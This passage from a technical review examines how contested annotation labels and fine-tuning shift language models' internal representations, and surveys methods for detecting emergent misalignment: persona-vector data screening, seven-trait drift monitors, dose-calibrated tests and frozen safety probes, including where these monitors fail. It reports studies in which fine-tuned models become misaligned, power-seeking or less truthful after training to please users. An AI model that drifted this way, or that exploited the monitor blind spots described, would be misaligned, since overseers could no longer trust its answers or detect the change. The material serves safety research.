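A model may represent contested claims differently even before it is trained on them. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic labellers to classify answers by Llama-2-7B as supported by a source text or hallucinated. One labeller compared each answer with reference answers, and the other was a separate language model acting as a judge. The hidden states varied more for answers on which the labellers disagreed,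 which were mostly borderline cases such as plausible paraphrases that went slightly beyond the source.

Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state reflects the same ambiguity as the labels. They don't report the size of the difference, and it could have other causes. For example, borderline answers may vary more in length, and the researchers filled unused positions after short answers with zeros, which would add variance. They also studied only one model and used no human annotators. The result gives a reason to measure hidden states on contested claims before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that disagreement changes those states.

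The relationship between surviving belief and misalignment probably doesn't carry over directly to contested claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded facts that the base model didn't already represent as true, because there would be no belief to contradict. Many contested claims are likely to resemble those excluded facts. For example, a model may have no firm representation of whether sweet Italian sausage is "the same" as mild. Training on either label could then set a threshold for "the same" without contradicting an existing belief.

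The proportion of false labels also matters. In the earlier example of three annotators who each err 20% of the time, about 10% of majority labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, and misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. At 5%, the models still gave no misaligned answers in the tests, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports damage to safety and accuracy at 10%, but it compares against GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so some of the damage could come from fine-tuning itself.

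These percentages are a poor guide to how much annotator error is safe. A model wrote the incorrect answers in the mixtures on request, so they may share a style or an apparent intention. Annotators' mistakes come from different people and should be less likely to strengthen one particular character. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written datasets. An experiment on contested labels would therefore need a control model trained on human data without disagreement.

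Training on people's judgements can make a model's statements diverge from its beliefs even without false labels. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied models trained to satisfy users. After this training, the association between what a model claimed and the information it had fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that the training had made the model less inclined to report the truth without making it worse at identifying it. Disagreement among annotators could have a similar effect if some of them reward confident or pleasing answers over accurate ones, but the study didn't test this.

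The experiments with false answers correspond more closely to annotators who are consistently wrong in the same way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still detected the correct answer when the output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In this respect, the models resemble per-annotator models, with Bob as an annotator whose mistakes follow a rule.

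The models' training favored keeping the correct answers, because prompts without Bob's name still required them. A per-annotator model also has to reproduce several people's judgements, so it would probably keep the information that separates them. But if a model is trained only on majority labels and most annotators share Bob's error, nothing in the training loss favors continuing to represent the minority's correct answer, although brief fine-tuning may leave it in place.

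## Detecting the change before release

Developers can look for signs of an internal change in the data before fine-tuning, in checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and in the finished model. Most of the methods come from research on emergent misalignment and safety monitoring, where the data are usually plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Changes from contested labels are harder to detect, because the only change may be a different cut-off for what counts as "toxic".

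### Scoring the data before training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed screening a dataset before any training. The method starts by extracting a persona vector from the original model, a procedure described in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). Two contrasting prompts make the model answer the same questions once with the trait and once without it. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't express the intended trait. The persona vector v is the difference between the average hidden states of the two remaining sets of answers at one chosen layer.

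To screen a dataset, Chen and colleagues project the training data onto this vector. One simple score of this kind is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where y_i is the training answer to prompt x_i, ŷ_i is the answer the model would give without training, and h is the average hidden state over the answer. Subtracting the model's own answer removes most of what the prompt contributes. A positive score on a dishonesty vector means that the training answers lie further towards dishonesty than the model's own, so training will probably push the model that way.

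Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expressed the trait. That movement is measured after training. To forecast the trait from the training data, the data's score must also predict the movement, and it can fail to do so. In *Knowingly Wrong*, for example, dishonesty scores mostly ranked datasets correctly within a subject area but not across areas.

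The form of the data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably misalign models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did. A score that responds mainly to content could therefore flag documents that would do little damage.

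With contested labels, the score can fail for a simpler reason. Suppose a chatbot learns to answer "hate" or "offensive" about each post, and developers compare a dataset of majority labels with one that keeps every vote. A post with two votes for hate and one for offensive always has the answer "hate" in the majority dataset, but only two times in three in the other. It therefore changes the sum by

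$$\frac{1}{3}\big(h(x,\text{hate})-h(x,\text{offensive})\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A post with one vote for hate and two for offensive changes it by the same expression with the opposite sign. If the two kinds of post are equally common, and the label words affect the hidden state similarly in both, the changes cancel. The screen then gives both datasets the same score, even though training on one makes the model certain about contested posts and training on the other makes it unsure.

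### Persona vectors during pretraining

Anyone who tracks a model through training with a persona vector assumes that the vector still represents the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how early such vectors form and how long they last. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Models at this stage can't reliably follow instructions about how to behave, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character with the trait.

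Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Even the early vectors steered the fully post-trained model towards the corresponding trait. The traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

However, an early vector can produce a trait through steering and still be a poor way to monitor it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining (an angle of about 73°). If a model's hidden states moved by 1 along the final direction, the movement measured along the early vector would be only about 0.3. That measurement would also pick up movements unrelated to the final direction. Most of the rotation happened early in pretraining, so a vector taken just before fine-tuning should be a better measure.

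These vectors also represent how a model behaves rather than how it judges other people's text. Orgad and colleagues found that models use largely separate weights to generate harmful content and to detect it.

### Seven directions at every checkpoint

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) track a model during training along directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. As for a persona vector, they subtract the average activations under the discouraging prompts from those under the encouraging prompts, then scale the result to length one to get the trait direction d_t.

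Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The drift along trait t at checkpoint k is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

where h̄^(0) is the average before fine-tuning. The seven values together form the drift vector.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the final drift vectors. Movement along this axis meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, even the mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as the bad medical advice, though not as far.

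The alarm uses a regression for each model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. They tested the regressions on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three new datasets.

| Input to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
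|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Position on the dominant axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions matters, since seven random ones missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The type of regression also matters. The figures for the seven traits come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A linear regression on the same seven numbers missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones.

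The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Its main advantage is that developers need to generate and grade answers only when it raises an alarm.

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor responds to harm or to fine-tuning in general by training each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers also produced substantial drift, which in Llama was 72% as large as the drift from the dangerous advice. The seven-trait monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones, so the pattern across traits contained information beyond the total distance.

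The calibration doesn't always carry over to other settings. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned from the start.

Results on full fine-tuning conflict. Nghiem and colleagues found that it moved their models in nearly the same direction as low-rank adaptation, with a cosine of at least 0.91 in the dangerous runs. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation moved that model along a misaligned-persona axis, while full fine-tuning on identical data moved it slightly or clearly the other way. The models, data and axes all differ, so both results may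 be right. Either way, a score computed from the data alone can't reflect the choice of training method.

### Known doses of harmful advice

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tests finished models mainly through their answers. The approach resembles calibrating a laboratory scale by checking that identical objects weigh the same and measuring a series of known weights. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. A separate model classifies the answers.

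As a check, Kaplan compared each model with itself by asking every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, but on the self-interest questions, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, as expected from chance.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the dose of harmful data, meaning the share of questions with subtly harmful answers. Every dose used the same questions and the same amount of training. Kaplan compared the results with a model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points, and the movement of the hidden states along Nghiem and colleagues' power-seeking direction.

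| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal movement, relative to 100% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The smallest dose with a detectable effect was 90% with reasoning on and 50% with reasoning off. With reasoning off, the 25% dose produced a change of 4.7 points, which was too small to establish with 30 questions. Questions closer to the training data were more sensitive. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice.

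Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, it was about 3 points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off. The test is more precise with reasoning on because nearly all the answers are acceptable, so they vary less. The test still missed the changes at lower doses because reasoning kept most of those changes out of the answers.

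At the 75% dose, only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the change from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, meaningless filler of the same length reduced it from 23 points to 15, though that effect is less certain. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. If a moderation model can reason, developers should therefore run the same test with reasoning on and off.

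The internal readings tracked the dose well but were not specific to harm. Training on correct medical advice alone moved Qwen along the power-seeking direction, and adding harmful content moved it further by about half as much. On some traits, the readings also differed between random seeds by up to about 20% of the full movement. Changing the test prompts shifted them by only 1–3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be much too small. For contested labels, the right comparison is therefore between models trained on the same posts with different targets, over several seeds, rather than between a fine-tuned model and its base version.

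### A probe in two dimensions

Linear probes can test a specific concept, such as toxicity, more directly than a set of general traits can. But a frozen probe can stop working after training for several reasons, which have quite different implications for the concept.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and toxicity lies along the first. Harmless texts average −1 on that coordinate and toxic texts average +1. Both classes average zero on the second coordinate, and within each class the two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A probe flags a text when the first coordinate is above zero. If the values are normally distributed, the probe classifies 84% of texts correctly and has an AUROC of 0.92.

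Now suppose fine-tuning moves both classes by −1.5 along the first coordinate, rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, or moves the class averages closer together, to −0.1 and +0.1, without changing the variation within each class.

| Change | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts flagged | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy | Refitted probe, accuracy | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
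| None | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 1 |
| Shift by −1.5 | 1% | 31% | 0.92 | 65% | 84% | 1 |
| Rotation by 90° | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 84% | 1 |
| Averages shrink to ±0.1 | 46% | 54% | 0.56 | 54% | 54% | 0.70 |

After the shift, the averages are −2.5 and −0.5, so both classes lie mostly below the old cut-off. The ranking is intact, and a refitted probe recovers by moving its cut-off to −1.5. After the rotation, toxicity lies along the second coordinate, so the frozen probe detects only noise, but a refitted probe again recovers fully. The refitted probe fails only in the last case, because the classes there overlap almost completely.

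CKA stays at 1 after both the shift and the rotation. For the last case, assume that each text keeps its distance from its class average. The variance of the first coordinate falls from 2 to 1.01, and the covariance between its old and new values is 1.1. The second coordinate has a variance of 1 throughout, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1.1^2+1^2}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1.01^2+1^2}}\approx 0.70$$

A real hidden state has far more coordinates. BERT's has 768. If all but the first varied independently with a variance of 1 and stayed the same, CKA would be 0.998, which would hardly show that the model had lost nearly all of its ability to separate toxic from harmless texts.

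Developers can also try to repair the frozen probe without new labels, using a method called realignment. They run the same texts through both models and fit an affine map, Ah + b, that brings the new hidden states as close as possible to the old ones. For the shift, the map adds 1.5 to the first coordinate. For the rotation, it reverses the rotation. In the last case, it multiplies the first coordinate by about 1.09, which leaves accuracy at 54% because no rescaling can separate the classes again.

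Realignment helps to distinguish a concept that has moved from one that has been lost. But it can also hide the change that researchers studying disagreement want to find. If training on majority votes moved every post towards "harmless", realignment would move them all back, and the realigned probe would show no change. Researchers should therefore record the frozen probe's scores before realigning it.

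### Probes on updated models

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes' performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The experiments relied mostly on synthetic texts and a small language model. An affine map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. The rest required stretching or mixing some directions, so real drift is more complicated than the rotation in the two-dimensional example.

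Larger models show smaller losses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after various updates. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, rarely did much damage. Low-rank adaptation lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, where each case was one combination of model, probe, update, layer and seed. This rose to 54% when the adaptation was applied to a quantised model.

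Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or reach 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Duan suggests that narrow features like these may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. The distinction between a quoted slur and a direct insult might be fragile for the same reason, though Duan didn't test it.

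By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found almost no loss in probe performance. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that deliberately contained alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned successor and to a reasoning successor trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction between the two classes had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

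A 35° rotation in the two-dimensional example would lower AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. The real probes did better, partly because the hidden states had moved in directions along which the prompts hardly varied, so most of the separation along the old direction remained. Rotation alone is therefore poor evidence that a probe has failed. It also isn't specific to safety, since 38 control directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

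The conflict with Duan's results may arise partly from where each study probed the model. Duan used the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer, and included six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose a layer where the classes were easy to separate. Laubrock found that post-training mostly reorganises the states from which a model answers, so a probe at the last token should become stale sooner. A study of contested labels could report results for both positions, since a change in how the model represents the text and a change near the answer mean different things for the concept.

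Any such comparison also needs a probe that worked before fine-tuning. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), truth probes reached an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out data for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B before the researchers applied them to fine-tuned versions. Developers would have to check this baseline on contested posts specifically, because a probe can do well overall and still perform close to chance on them.

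### A cut-off that stops working

Most tests of frozen probes measure ranking, which stays the same when the cut-off shifts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also tested the cut-off. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each cut-off so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and cut-offs to updated versions of the models. Their main results cover 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

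The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. Between two later versions of Mistral-7B, that share fell by about 95%, and the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%. Across all 18 combinations, a rule based on changes in AUROC would not have classified any probe as stale.

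A fairly small shift can have this effect. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off for flagging 1% is 2.33. If the mean rises to 1.3, the probe flags 15%. Shire and Kim turned this reasoning into a check that needs only a stored set of harmless prompts. It estimates how much the flagged share has changed:

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

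Here T is the cut-off, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores, with subscript 0 for before the update and 1 for after. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the first group of updates, tested at many layers, it caught 92% of the cases in which the flagged share had at least doubled or halved, while the rule based on AUROC caught 2%. The check raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases.

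Resetting the cut-off using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%. Realignment was less successful. With ridge regression, a common type of map, it preserved AUROC but left the flagged share off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Duan judged repairs by AUROC, so the successful ones don't show that realignment restores the cut-off.

Shire and Kim found that thresholds can change a lot during ordinary post-training. But they measured the threshold of an external probe, so the models themselves may not have become stricter or more lenient. To measure a model's own threshold, one could compare its log-odds of "toxic" versus "not toxic" on the same posts before and after training.

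### What a trait monitor would miss

Nghiem and colleagues, Kaplan, Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim either compared harmful with harmless training data or tested whether probes could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. None of them tested the effect of contested labels. Some of their datasets may include items that annotators disagreed about, but the main results don't report these items separately.

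A trait monitor could miss a threshold shift in "toxic" in two cases. If fine-tuning changes only the constant term in the readout, the hidden states stay the same, so all seven trait readings are exactly zero. If the hidden states do shift, each reading is the length of the shift multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the trait direction, so a shift of 1.5 at 84° to the harmlessness direction would register as only about 0.16.

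The choice of prompts also makes the change harder to detect. Nghiem and colleagues averaged over questions on topics such as software design and loneliness, which don't require the model to judge whether a post is toxic. A change that appears only during moderation wouldn't show up in that average. Even if the prompts were posts to moderate, training on majority labels could push some contested posts towards "toxic" and others towards "harmless", leaving the average unchanged.

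Another limitation is that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the alarm to predict misaligned answers to general questions. A moderation model that has become stricter about insults may answer all of those questions well, so the regression would probably not flag it. Adding a "toxic" direction would help only if developers also calibrated the monitor on models with known threshold shifts.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide the change. Suppose 45% of posts are unanimously harmless, 45% are unanimously toxic and 10% are contested. Their average scores on a toxicity direction are −3, +3 and +0.5 respectively, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and posts scoring above zero are flagged. If training lowers every score by 1, the shares of posts flagged change as follows.

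| Posts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously harmless | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Contested | 69% | 31% |
| Unanimously toxic | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| All posts | 52% | 47% |

The share falls by 38 points among contested posts but by only 5 points overall, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A test on unanimous posts alone would detect almost no change. Splitting the results by type of post also helps identify the cause, because general damage to the model should affect both types, while hard and soft labels differ only on contested posts.

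Developers need the individual votes to make this split. A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute, since even classifiers trained on soft labels identified contested comments only slightly better than word counts did. The test set also needs enough contested items to reveal a difference between models. If two models give different labels on 20% of HateXplain's 950 contested test posts, the standard error of the difference in flagged shares is √(0.2/950), or about 1.5 percentage points. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest detectable difference is about 4 points, ignoring variation between random seeds.

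Developers could calibrate such a test with doses like Kaplan's. They could train several models on the same posts, the first with soft labels on every post and the others with majority labels on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the contested posts. If the change in a frozen probe's scores grew with that percentage, and exceeded the difference between models trained on identical labels with different seeds, the way the developers handled disagreement would be the likely cause.
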